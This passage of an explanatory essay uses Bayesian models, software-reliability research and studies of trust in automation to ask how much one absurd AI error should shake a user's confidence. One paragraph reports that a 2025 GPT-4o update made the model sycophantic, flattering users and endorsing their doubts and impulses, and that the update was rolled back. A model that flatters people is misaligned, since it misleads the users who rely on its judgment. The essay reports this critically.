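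The drawback is that old evidence fades at the same rate whether or not anything has happened. A change-point observer instead asks how likely it is that the system changed at some point, and discards the old record only to the extent that a change looks probable. Suppose that the assistant normally misreads one invoice in 200, that a bad update would make it misread one in 10, and that before each invoice there is a one-in-1,000 chance that such an update has just arrived. For every invoice the observer does two things:

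1. It raises the probability that the assistant has got worse, to allow for an update since the last invoice.
2. It applies Bayes' rule to the result. An error is 20 times as likely after a bad update as before one (10 percent against 0.5 percent), so it multiplies the odds of a bad update by 20. A correct reading is slightly less likely after a bad update (90 percent against 99.5 percent), so it multiplies the odds by about 0.90.

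After a long run without errors, these two steps nearly balance, and the probability of a bad update settles at about 1 percent. The table shows what happens next.

| What the bookkeeper sees | Probability that the assistant has got worse |
|---|---|
| The first misreading | 17% |
| Then 10 correct readings | 8% |
| Or 30 correct readings | 2% |
| Or 9 correct readings and a second misreading | 65% |
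| Then 9 more correct readings and a third misreading | 94% |

She can tell whether the misreading was a one-off or the start of a shift only from the readings that follow. If it was a one-off, about 30 readings without an error remove nearly all of her suspicion. If the assistant has really become this much worse, more errors should soon appear, and two or three close together are enough to confirm it.

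The change-point observer also reacts more sharply to the misreading than the beta-binomial observer and recovers sooner. Its expected error rate for the next invoice rises from about 0.6 percent to 2.2 percent, then falls to 0.7 percent after 30 correct readings. The beta-binomial observer needs 201 correct readings to undo a smaller rise. A sharp loss of confidence followed by a quick recovery can therefore be rational for someone who knows that software gets updated.

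This works well only for large changes, because one user's own experience is hardly enough to detect a small decline in accuracy. Suppose the update had doubled the error rate, from 0.5 to 1 percent. A thousand invoices at the new rate would typically contain ten errors, a result only about seven times as likely at 1 percent as at 0.5 percent. Starting from a 1 percent suspicion, the bookkeeper would still put the probability of a change below 7 percent.

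How much the first misreading should change her estimate depends heavily on how often bad updates arrive. If the chance of a bad update is one in 10,000 per invoice, the misreading should leave her only about 2 percent sure that the assistant has got worse. If it is one in 100, she should be about 70 percent sure. If she learns that the maker replaced the model last night, and thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the replacement is this much worse, a single misreading today should make her 83 percent sure. She therefore needs some idea of how often deployed AI systems change, and how often those changes make them worse.

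### Changes that developers have reported

Developers' reports show that such changes are common enough to take seriously, and that users may not hear about them in time. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that it did not proactively announce the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its automated evaluations had generally looked good, as had a small user trial, though some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI began rolling back the update on April 28.

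According to the same post, GPT-4o in ChatGPT had received five major updates since May 2024, or about one every ten weeks. Someone who reads 100 invoices a week would read about 1,000 between updates, so one update per 1,000 invoices is realistic for a product like this. But most updates are presumably not harmful, so the one-in-1,000 chance of a harmful update in the example above is probably too high. The GPT-4o case also involved a change in the model's manner and doesn't show that it made more factual mistakes.

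A model's answers can get worse even when the model itself hasn't changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces a decline in the quality of Claude's answers to three bugs in the systems that run the models. From August 5, 2025, one bug sent about 0.8 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on August 29 made this error much more frequent, and it affected 16 percent of requests in the worst hour, on August 31. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

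Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from the normal variation in user feedback, and its own evaluations didn't capture the problem. This fits the arithmetic above, since any one person would rarely encounter a fault that affects fewer than one request in a hundred. But the bad answers were clustered, because once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups too. Some users therefore got several poor answers in a row while others noticed nothing, and both groups' reports could be accurate. For a user stuck on the wrong server, a second error soon after the first was a sign of a common cause.

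Something similar happened in the spring of 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three separate changes:

- On March 4, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does before it answers, to reduce delays. It told users about this change in the product, and reversed it on April 7 after they complained.
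- On March 26, it released a change that was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it again on every later turn, so the model seemed forgetful until the company fixed the bug on April 10.
- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the model's code worse. One evaluation later showed a 3 percent drop, and the company removed the instruction on April 20.

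Each change affected different users at different times, and neither the company's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems at first. A user with good records had a better chance of detecting them. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. The symptoms she described closely match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm all of her claims. She could compare behavior before and after the shift because she had logs, which include the unremarkable sessions that people forget.

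An announced update can make a product less accurate without changing its name. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to give shorter and less flattering answers. By OpenAI's figures, the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of the company's measures, though fewer than the model it had offered in August. Someone who had checked 200 answers in mid-October would have tested a somewhat more accurate system than the one she was using in November.

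A user can also get a different model without choosing one. OpenAI (2026) mentions in its autumn 2026 release notes that some paying users may find GPT-6.1 Terra in a default setting that previously had GPT-6.1 Sol.

Updates can also make an old error out of date. When OpenAI introduced a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, it claimed that, on OpenAI's own financial, medical and legal questions, answers with at least one factual error were about 68 percent less common than with GPT-5.5 Instant. If a claim like that holds for the user's own tasks, the user should give less weight to both the errors and the successes of the earlier model.

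Users may also believe that a system has got worse when it has not. In 2023, many accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 "dumber", and the company denied making major changes. A common explanation at the time, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025), was that the first amazement had worn off and people had begun to notice flaws that were there all along. If so, users were noticing a larger share of the errors, like the bookkeeper who starts to check more carefully.

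In October 2025, OpenAI investigated weeks of user complaints that Codex, its programming agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that a dedicated team worked on the question full-time for a week and found no single large cause. The team did find several smaller problems, including slightly worse performance on some older hardware and a loss of accuracy when the system had to summarize a long conversation repeatedly.

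It also explained a conspicuous error in which Codex switched languages mid-answer, for example from English to Korean. A user who saw this might well have concluded that the whole system was breaking down. Tibo traced the error to a bug in the software that constrains the model's output, and estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions. Once users receive a fix for such a bug, the old error is weak evidence about the version they now have.

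## When one rare error reveals a hidden fault

The beta-binomial observer, who estimates a single error rate by counting, only doubles that estimate after the $48,000 misreading. The bookkeeper could object that this misses her worry. She thinks the assistant either works properly or has something wrong with it, and she wants to know how likely a fault is, given the misreading, rather than where one error rate lies between 0 and 100 percent.

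### A sound assistant or a flawed one

The first example of Bayes' rule, with its sound and flawed assistants, used a simple mixture model, in which a system may belong to any of several types with different error rates. This example uses more pessimistic assumptions. A sound assistant still misreads one plain total in 10,000, but a flawed one misreads one in 100, and before her first check the bookkeeper thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her assistant is flawed.

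A sound assistant gets through 200 invoices without a slip 98.0 percent of the time, and a flawed one 13.4 percent of the time. After 200 correct readings, therefore,

probability of a flaw = (0.30 × 0.134) ÷ (0.30 × 0.134 + 0.70 × 0.980) ≈ 5.5%

The error rate she should expect on the next invoice is the average of the two types' rates, weighted by their probabilities:

expected error rate = 0.0553 × 1% + 0.9447 × 0.01% ≈ 0.065%

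A flawed assistant is 100 times as likely as a sound one to misread the next total. The misreading therefore multiplies the odds of a flaw by 100, from about 1:17 to about 6:1, and the probability of a flaw rises from 5.5 percent to 85 percent. The error rate she expects rises to about 0.86 percent, thirteen times what it was. Each correct reading after that multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.9999, or about 0.990, so it takes about 463 correct readings to restore the earlier odds.

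The mixture-model observer reacts much more sharply than the beta-binomial observer, but ends with a slightly lower estimate of the error rate, 0.86 percent compared with 0.99. They differ mainly in how reliable they thought the assistant was before the error, because in the mixture model 200 correct readings had nearly ruled out a flaw. Anyone who uses this argument to defend a steep loss of confidence must also defend the high confidence that came before it. If the bookkeeper now expects one total in 20 to be wrong, the mixture model doesn't justify her estimate, because even if she were certain of a flaw, she should expect only one error in 100.

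### How much depends on the assumed types

The table keeps the 70 and 30 percent and the 200 correct readings, but changes the error rates of the two types.

| A sound assistant misreads | A flawed assistant misreads | Expected error rate before the misreading | After it | Correct readings needed to restore the earlier odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.034% | 0.080% | 2,558 |
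| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.065% | 0.86% | 463 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 0.010% | 0.010% | 66 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.16% | 0.47% | 255 |
| Never | 1 in 100 | 0.054% | 1.00% | No number is enough |

If a flawed assistant misreads one total in ten, the worst flaw in the table, a single error barely changes the bookkeeper's expected error rate. Such an assistant would get through 200 invoices without an error less than once in a billion tries, so the clean record had already ruled it out, and she should attribute the misreading to a sound assistant's bad luck. She should worry more about flaws that cause errors rarely enough to have stayed hidden through 200 checks but often enough to explain an error on the next invoice. If sound assistants misread one total in 10,000, no error rate she could assume for the flawed type would raise her expected error rate above about 1.2 percent after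 the misreading.

The length of the record matters just as much. If the assistant had read 1,000 invoices correctly before the misreading, instead of 200, the original two types would imply only a 0.2 percent chance of a flaw and an expected error rate of about 0.012 percent. She would then have little reason for the alarm that the same absurd error warrants after 200 invoices, unless she thinks the assistant may have changed in the meantime.

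### Software that might be perfect

The table's last row, in which a sound assistant never errs, is the extreme case. Engineers who assess safety-critical software have studied it. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyze systems with a backup that is "possibly perfect", such as the equipment that shuts down the reactor at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant. The main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that the software was faultless. The requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup is much simpler and doesn't depend on software, so an engineer might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

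Littlewood and Rushby use "perfect" to mean only that a system will never fail in a critical way, however long it is in use. An assessor who isn't certain that a system is perfect can still give a probability that it is. But a perfect system cannot fail, so under Bayes' rule a single failure reduces that probability to zero, and no later run of successes can raise it. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that if a failure turns up in final assurance testing, the claim of perfection no longer holds and engineers must replace the whole backup. They accept that engineers may find and repair faults earlier in development.

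In an illustration with plausible numbers, they put the chance that the main system fails on a demand at 1 in 1,000, the chance that the backup is imperfect at 1 in 100, and the chance of a cause that defeats both at 1 in 100,000. They also assume, to be cautious, that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The chance that the whole arrangement fails on a demand is then at most about

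1/100,000 + (1/1,000 × 1/100) = 2 in 100,000

If the backup failed once in its final tests and stayed in place anyway, the 1/100 would become 1, and the limit would rise fiftyfold, to about 1 in 1,000. One failure of the main system would normally raise the limit far less, because the assessors had already allowed for occasional failures. It could raise the limit more if it made them doubt the requirements that both systems share.

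Passing many tests may do very little to show that a system is perfect. In *Conservative Claims about the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2015) consider an assessor who is 50 percent sure that a system is perfect and sees a 1 percent chance that its failure rate is above 1 in 1,000. Under the least favorable prior that fits those two beliefs, 100,000 tests without a failure raise her confidence in perfection only from 50 to 50.5 percent, because an almost perfect system would have passed them too. If she instead assumes that any imperfect system has a failure rate of at least 1 in 1,000, 10,000 tests without a failure make her 99.995 percent sure of perfection. But that assumption rules out systems that are very good but not perfect, which Zhao and colleagues consider unreasonable.

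### How long the next test should be

A strong reaction to one failure can also come from wanting to be very sure that a system is reliable, even without hidden types or a belief in perfection. Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, ask how long a system should have to run without failing after it has failed a test and engineers have removed the fault. They start from a uniform prior, as in the simplest counting model. Their example, again from a nuclear reactor, requires 99 percent confidence that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 1,000, which it can meet by handling 4,602 demands in a row without a failure.

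One proposal was to give the repaired system the same test again, with no credit for its earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright found that this can be too lenient, because it ignores the failure as well as the successes. They calculated that the length of the next test should depend on when the failure came.

| The first failure comes on demand | Further demands the system must handle without failing |
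|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 |

The total is 6,635 in every row. An early failure is a sign of poor quality, so the next test should be longer than the original. After a late failure, the system's earlier successes still count in part. A system allowed to keep retaking the original test would eventually pass, however bad it was.

Suppose the bookkeeper had planned to stop checking once she was 95 percent sure that the assistant misreads fewer than one total in 100. Starting from a uniform prior, that takes 298 correct readings in a row, so after 200 she needed 98 more. After the misreading on invoice 201, she needs 271 more. Her best estimate of the error rate is still below 1 percent, but she has lost most of her progress toward 95 percent certainty.

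Littlewood and Wright think a limit on the failure rate is the wrong requirement for safety-critical systems. Being 99 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 leaves a 1 percent chance that it is higher, and the requirement puts no limit on how much higher. If the system failed half the time in that case, that 1 percent chance would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of failure on the next demand, five times the 0.1 percent limit.

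They prefer a requirement about future performance, such as 99 percent confidence that the next 46 demands will all go well. This also takes 4,602 demands without a failure at first, but one failure raises the total to 9,229. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the first test, the system must handle 4,627 more, so a failed test always makes the next one longer under this standard.

The system gets no credit for the repair under either rule, because nobody knows how much the removed fault contributed to the failure rate. Littlewood and Wright concede that their rules are not cautious enough in one respect, since a repair can introduce a new and worse fault.

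### The least favorable prior

Few people can defend a complete prior of the kind these calculations need. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) analyse driverless cars using only two statements from an assessor: how confident she is that the car's rate of fatal accidents meets its design goal, and the lowest rate that any car could achieve. That lowest rate is above zero, so the analysis gives no weight to a rate of zero. Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, then uses the prior that fits these statements and gives the least reassuring answer. Earlier versions covered only systems that had never failed, but they extended the method to records with failures because AI systems do fail in operation.

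They prove that the least favorable prior contains just two failure rates, a good one, g, that meets the design goal and a bad one, b, that doesn't. If c is the assessor's prior confidence in the goal, then after k failures in n miles

lowest confidence in the claim = c × L(g) ÷ [c × L(g) + (1 − c) × L(b)]

where L(x) = x^k × (1 − x)^(n − k)

This method uses the bookkeeper's mixture of a sound and a flawed type, but sets the two error rates to make the answer as unfavorable as the assessor's stated beliefs allow. After one death in the car example, the least favorable error rate for a good car is the lowest one the assessor permits. A death is least likely with an almost perfect car, so assuming that rate makes the death count as heavily as possible against the car being good.

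In their example, the car is designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers, who had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles. An assessor who is 90 percent confident that the car meets this goal needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95 percent sure that it is at least as safe as a human. An assessor who is only 10 percent confident needs 476 million. A RAND Corporation study that used no prior belief about the car's safety calculated 275 million.

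After one death, strong prior confidence no longer reduces the number of miles needed to support a safety claim. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how many miles it would take to claim a rate of about 4 deaths per billion miles when one death has occurred. Under the least favorable prior, the assessor who was 90 percent confident needs 3.88 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a uniform prior.

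They also ask how many further miles without a death would make up for the one that occurred. As the record gets very long, this number levels off at 1 divided by the design goal, or about 9.2 billion miles in their example. Similarly, the bookkeeper's 463 readings would be the same however many correct ones came before, while the number in the counting model grows with the record.

A maker may respond to a failure by releasing a new version. Under this method, how much the old record then counts depends on how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is 99 percent confident, the new version must drive about 19 million miles of its own to support the same claim. If she is 80 percent confident, it must drive about 170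 million, more than the old version did, because she no longer has direct grounds for thinking that it meets the design goal.

No single prior is the most cautious for every purpose. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that a prior chosen to give the lowest confidence in a limit on the failure rate can give an overly optimistic average failure rate. So before the bookkeeper can "assume the worst", she has to decide whether she wants to be careful about the expected number of misreadings, her confidence in a limit, or the chance of getting through the month without a misreading.

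### When one loss dominates the estimate

So far, every misreading has counted equally, but a single severe one may completely change the estimate of how much harm errors will cause. Littlewood and Rushby define risk as the rate of a failure multiplied by the severity of its worst consequences. Severity is particularly hard to learn from experience when losses are fat-tailed, meaning that a few rare, enormous losses make up much of the total.

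Suppose a firm pays invoices on the assistant's readings without checking them. Of every 100 misreadings, 99 cost $20 to put right, and one sends out $48,000 that the firm never recovers. The expected loss per misreading is

0.99 × $20 + 0.01 × $48,000 ≈ $500

About 96 percent of this comes from the rare case. But there is a 60 percent chance that the firm's first 50 misreadings are all of the $20 kind. The average loss in its records would then be $20, one twenty-fifth of the true figure. If the next misreading costs $48,000, the average jumps to about $960, almost twice the true figure. That one misreading multiplies the estimated loss by 48 but hardly changes the firm's estimate of how often the assistant errs.

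The firm would be right to react strongly, because its earlier average contained no information about the losses that matter most. But it shouldn't treat $960 as the true average, since an average that depends on one event is very unreliable. It would do better to estimate how large a loss could be, for instance from its largest invoices and any limit its bank places on payments. Without such a limit, one future loss could exceed all the earlier ones combined.

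The bookkeeper caught the assistant's misreading before it cost anything, but she still learned that the assistant can be wrong by a factor of 100. If she had assumed that its mistakes would be small, such as a 3 read as an 8 in the last digit, she should greatly increase her estimate of what an unnoticed error could cost, even if her estimate of the error rate barely changes.

### Types chosen after the error

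A mixture model can justify almost any reaction if the user chooses the types afterward. In the main example, the bookkeeper thinks a flaw is 5.5 percent likely just before the misreading. Afterward, she will be about 50 percent sure of a flaw if she assumes that a sound assistant would make such a mistake once in 1,700 invoices, and about 99 percent sure if she assumes once in 170,000. She has no measurement of this rate, so if she has already panicked, she can pick a number that makes panic look rational. A colleague who shrugged off the error can justify his reaction the same way.

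Zhao and colleagues give a rule against this in their 2015 paper on perfection. An assessor may discard priors she finds unreasonable, but only before she sees the test results. She may not change her prior because she dislikes the conclusion it leads to. Few users write down their priors before an error, but the bookkeeper can at least ask whether she has grounds for her types besides the error.

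Suppose she knows that about one invoice in 100 comes from a supplier that writes 480,00 where the others write 480.00. An assistant that ignored the comma would read 480,00 as 48,000. It would misread about one total in 100, and would read 200 invoices correctly only if none of them came from that supplier. She could have described this flaw before the error, and if the misread invoice came from that supplier, the flaw explains the exact figure she saw. She can also test for it by giving the assistant more of that supplier's invoices. The explanation that the assistant "has some deep problem" has none of these advantages, so she should give it much less credit for explaining the error.

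The same 2015 paper raises another objection, which applies to every two-type example above. It argues that giving weight to an exact nonzero failure rate, such as one in 100, is generally unreasonable unless one has detailed knowledge of a difficult event that occurs with a known frequency. Its example of such an event is the leap second, an occasional adjustment to official time that has caused system failures.

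The steep rise doesn't depend on exact rates, though. Suppose we replace each rate with a beta distribution that has the same average, setting a to 1 and b to 9,999 for the sound type and 99 for the flawed type. The misreading raises the expected error rate from 0.051 to 0.56 percent, an elevenfold increase instead of a thirteenfold one. The recovery changes much more, taking about 1,750 correct readings to restore the earlier odds instead of 463, because a flawed assistant may now have a fairly low error rate and go a long time before it errs again. The bookkeeper can therefore rely on the direction and rough size of the rise more than on any exact number of invoices needed to undo it.

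A prior belief in perfection is much harder to defend for an AI assistant. Anyone who knows that language models make mistakes should give no weight to an error rate of zero, so one error should not be decisive. Littlewood and Rushby reserve the claim of perfection for very simple systems that engineers have analyzed extensively, and a language model is neither simple nor open to that kind of analysis. Their stronger conclusion, that one failure destroys the claim, therefore doesn't apply to language models. The argument for a hidden flaw still holds, because it requires only that a system without the flaw errs very rarely.

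### People who expect machines to be perfect

Some users may hold such a prior anyway. Psychologists use the term "perfect automation schema" for a tendency to see automated systems as infallible. *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems* argues that people commonly assume a machine is perfect until they have some evidence about it. It cites ChatGPT users who trusted output that turned out to contain false references.

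Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, divided the schema into high expectations of automation and all-or-none thinking, and wrote a questionnaire to measure both. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes all-or-none thinking as the belief that automation either works perfectly or not at all. In two studies, participants answered the questionnaire, worked with imperfect automated aids and reported their trust. All-or-none thinking was associated with larger drops in trust after the aids made errors, but high expectations were not. The two parts were only weakly related.

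This pattern is roughly what one would expect mathematically. A person who has high expectations because she firmly believes that a system's error rate is low should change her estimate very little after one error. An all-or-none thinker believes instead that a system either never errs or errs often. Suppose the bookkeeper believed that assistants either never misread a plain total or misread one in ten. After 200 correct readings, she would put the chance that hers was the bad type at about 3 in 10 billion. One misreading would nevertheless make her certain that it was, and she would expect it to misread a tenth of all future totals, even though it had read 200 out of 201 correctly. Her reasoning would be valid, but she would have started by ruling out assistants that are very good but not perfect.

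Participants in these studies rated their trust instead of estimating error rates, so we can't tell whether they reasoned this way. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, and suggests the schema as a possible cause. All-or-none thinking could explain this underestimation, but so could several other things, such as remembering errors better than successes.

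What a system is called can also affect how much people trust it after an error. In an experiment in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, participants saw a financial prediction system make a mistake. Their average trust afterward was 62.65 if the experimenters had called it an algorithm and 67.07 if they had called it AI, and the difference remained after accounting for trust just before the mistake. Participants also saw the algorithm as more mechanical and repetitive than the AI. They may have expected a mechanical system to repeat its mistakes, which would make one mistake stronger evidence of a lasting fault, but the trust ratings don't establish that.

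Other evidence suggests that people don't expect AI to be perfect. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, gave participants a simulated medical X-ray task with advice that supposedly came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The advice was perfect at first, then included failures, then became perfect again. Participants trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the novice least, and rated their reliability in the same order. Trust fell after the failures and recovered afterward, and participants forgave the AI about as readily as the humans. If they had started out certain that the AI was perfect, they would probably have rated it at least as highly as the expert and been slower to forgive it.

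## What failing an easy task says about ability

The calculations with a sound and a flawed assistant depended on how often a sound assistant misreads a plainly printed total, which the bookkeeper had never measured. She has a much better idea of how often a competent clerk would make that mistake, and she may use that rate for the assistant without noticing. If a clerk entered $48,000 for a clearly printed $480, she would doubt his competence more than if he had misread a smudged carbon copy. Test designers have worked out when that inference is right for people, but it is less clear that anyone should apply it to an AI.

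### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory is a family of models that predict whether someone will answer a question correctly from that person's ability and the question's difficulty. The simplest of them, the one-parameter or Rasch model, measures both on the same scale:

probability of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Someone whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly, and each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of doing so by the constant e, about 2.718.

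Suppose the bookkeeper is testing an applicant for a clerk's job. She thinks he is equally likely to be strong (ability 2) or weak (ability 0), and she can ask him an easy question (difficulty −2) or a hard one (difficulty 2).

| Question | A strong clerk fails | A weak clerk fails | Likelihood ratio of a failure | Chance that he is weak, after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1.8% | 11.9% | 6.6 | 87% |
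| Hard | 50% | 88% | 1.8 | 64% |

A strong clerk hardly ever fails the easy question, so failing it is good evidence that the applicant is weak. Failing the hard question is much less informative, because even strong clerks fail it half the time. But passing the hard question lowers the chance that the applicant is weak to 19 percent, while passing the easy one lowers it only to 47 percent.

The argument gets weaker when a question is too easy. In the Rasch model, this weak clerk is never more than about 7.4 times as likely to fail a question as the strong one, however easy it is. Real clerks also make slips unrelated to ability, such as hitting a key twice. If everyone slips on 2 percent of questions, the likelihood ratio for the easy question drops from 6.6 to 3.6. For an extremely easy question (difficulty −6), it drops from 7.4 to 1.1, because almost nobody fails such a question for lack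 of ability.

A failure reveals the most about ability when the task is one that able people almost never get wrong but less able people sometimes do. Reading $480 in large type may be too easy to distinguish them. A clerk who entered it as $48,000 probably mistyped it, so a bookkeeper would learn little about how well he reads invoices.

### When only the score counts

The table compares an applicant who failed an easy question with one who failed a hard question, and neither answered any other question. The result changes if both answer the same set of questions.

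In the Rasch model, every question contributes a divisor of 1 + e^(ability − difficulty) to the probability of a set of answers, whether the answer was right or wrong. Each correct answer also contributes a factor of e^(ability − difficulty). Multiplying these together gives

probability of the answers = e^(ability × number correct) × e^(−total difficulty of the questions answered correctly) ÷ (product of all the divisors)

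Ability appears only in the first factor and in the divisors. The divisors are the same for everyone who took the test, and the middle factor cancels when we compare a strong clerk with a weak one because it doesn't involve ability. Only the number of correct answers is left, so for a fixed set of questions, which ones someone failed doesn't affect the estimate of his ability.

The two clerks show how this works. Suppose the applicant answers both questions and gets one right.

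| Answers | Probability for a strong clerk | Probability for a weak clerk | Ratio, weak to strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy right, hard wrong | 49.1% | 77.6% | 1.58 |
| Easy wrong, hard right | 0.90% | 1.42% | 1.58 |

If a test taker gets only one of two questions right and fails the easy one, he must have passed the hard one. The failure counts heavily against him, but the pass counts heavily for him, and the two effects cancel exactly unless the model allows for slips or lucky guesses.

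The second pattern is about 55 times rarer than the first for both clerks. If an applicant fails the easy question and passes the hard one, the bookkeeper shouldn't rate him lower for it, but she should wonder whether her ranking of the questions fits him, since he may have grown up with a different currency format. An AI that fails tasks people can do but passes ones they can't should raise the same doubt about judging it by what people find difficult.

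Suppose 50 of the 201 invoices had been crumpled receipts. By the same reasoning, the bookkeeper's final estimate of the assistant's ability in the Rasch model should be the same whether its one error was on a crumpled receipt or a plain total.

### Predicting ChatGPT's mistakes in math

Dreyfuss and Raux studied whether people apply this way of thinking to AI. They define human projection as the belief that whatever predicts human performance also predicts AI performance. For difficulty, they write it as a weighted average:

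perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

If λ is 1, a person judges how hard tasks are for the AI entirely by how hard they are for people. If λ is 0, she doesn't project human difficulty onto the AI at all.

The researchers needed tasks on which human difficulty would be a misleading guide to AI performance, so they used 414 multiple-choice math problems from an international test for schoolchildren. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82 percent correctly, compared with 67 percent for the adults. It failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of human difficulty, so knowing how hard a problem was for people gave almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would solve it. These results don't establish whether later models show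 the same pattern.

Participants solved ten problems each and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, had answered each one correctly. Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80 percent, which was almost exactly right. But their estimates fell from around 90 percent on the easiest problems to 65 percent on the hardest, while ChatGPT's actual accuracy hardly varied. Their estimates for a human fell about twice as steeply, from 85 to 30 percent. The gentler slope for ChatGPT may partly reflect a higher opinion of its math, and not just a weaker tendency to judge it by what humans find hard. Participants who were most optimistic about humans gave estimates for them that fell about as gently as those for ChatGPT.

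The researchers then showed each participant one more answer, right or wrong, to an easy or a hard problem, and asked again how likely it was that the same agent had solved a different, hard problem. As projection predicts, people lowered their estimates more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

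The effect of easy failures was modest. In the researchers' regression, failing a typical easy problem (one that 9 percent of people missed) lowered the estimate for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than failing a typical hard one (which 77 percent missed). For a human, the difference was about 11 points. Successes mattered more. Solving a hard problem raised the estimate for ChatGPT by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people may also have reasoned from one task to similar tasks, which would make an easy failure seem less relevant to the hard problem they were asked about.

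Someone who knew that ChatGPT failed a fifth of problems at every level of difficulty would have reacted the same way to a failure on an easy problem as to one on a hard problem. The participants didn't know this, because the researchers had shown them nothing about its record in math. Their beliefs about this model were wrong, but that alone doesn't show that they reasoned badly from the information they had.

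### Learning from sixty rounds of feedback

A second experiment gave people enough evidence to find out. Participants saw 60 math problems, half of them fairly easy for people and half hard. For each problem, they chose an AI or a random human to solve it, then learned whether that solver had succeeded. The AI was right 66 percent of the time on both kinds of problem. Humans were right on 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones. At the end, participants made a final choice of who would solve ten more problems of each kind.

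The best plan was to give the hard problems to the AI and the easy ones to humans, which would produce 14.4 correct answers out of 20 on average. Giving everything to the AI would produce 13.2, and giving everything to humans only 10.1.

The researchers introduced the AI to some participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They described it to others as a black box and removed every human reference. The share of participants who gave all the problems to the AI was 34 percent for Morgan, compared with 15 percent for the black box. Fewer chose the best plan with Morgan (55 percent) than with the black box (73 percent).

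Dreyfuss and Raux infer that a human-like presentation makes people project more. A person who projects fully and sees the AI beat humans on hard problems concludes that it is more able than they are, and so must beat them on easy problems too. The neutral version also lowered people's initial expectations of the AI, but the difference in full adoption remained when the researchers accounted for this.

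These figures come from a fairly small sample of 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, full adoption was also less common with the black box, but the best plan did not become more common. The researchers attribute the second result to participants who misjudged which problems were harder for people. For the smaller sample, the researchers therefore labeled the problems "grade school" and "high school".

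In this experiment, projection led people to rely on the AI too much, but the theory behind it also allows for the opposite mistake. Someone who stops using an AI never sees the results that would raise her opinion of it, so she can remain too pessimistic indefinitely, however good it is. The bookkeeper would be in that position if she went back to typing every total herself and never looked at the assistant's readings again.

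### Useless answers about car seats

The third study, a field experiment, is closer to the bookkeeper's situation because participants saw a series of good answers before the bad ones. It used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches a user's question to a stock of answers that people have checked, rather than writing its own, so when it fails, it gives good advice on the wrong subject.

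Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations with the chatbot Dewey for pairs in which two users asked the same thing and both got useless answers, one much stranger than the other. For example, when asked which car seat to buy, Dewey told one user where in the car to install the seat and told another which baby food was best. Parents rated the answers in each pair as equally useless. To measure how strange each failure was, the researchers asked other parents how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in that way.

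They then showed 905 people, nearly all of them current or expectant parents, three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more reasonable failures and half saw the stranger ones. After each answer, participants estimated the chance that Dewey would answer a random parenting question correctly. The useless answers lowered this estimate in both groups, but the drop was 80 percent larger for those who saw the stranger failures, and their trust ratings also fell 75 percent further.

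The stranger failures also made participants less likely to use Dewey. At the end, participants could choose a link to Dewey or to a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable failures, 49 percent chose Dewey, compared with 39 percent of those who had seen strange ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3 percent of the first group and 1.3 percent of the second asked Dewey at least one question. The difference in use is statistically significant, but the users numbered about 15 in the first group and 6 in the second.

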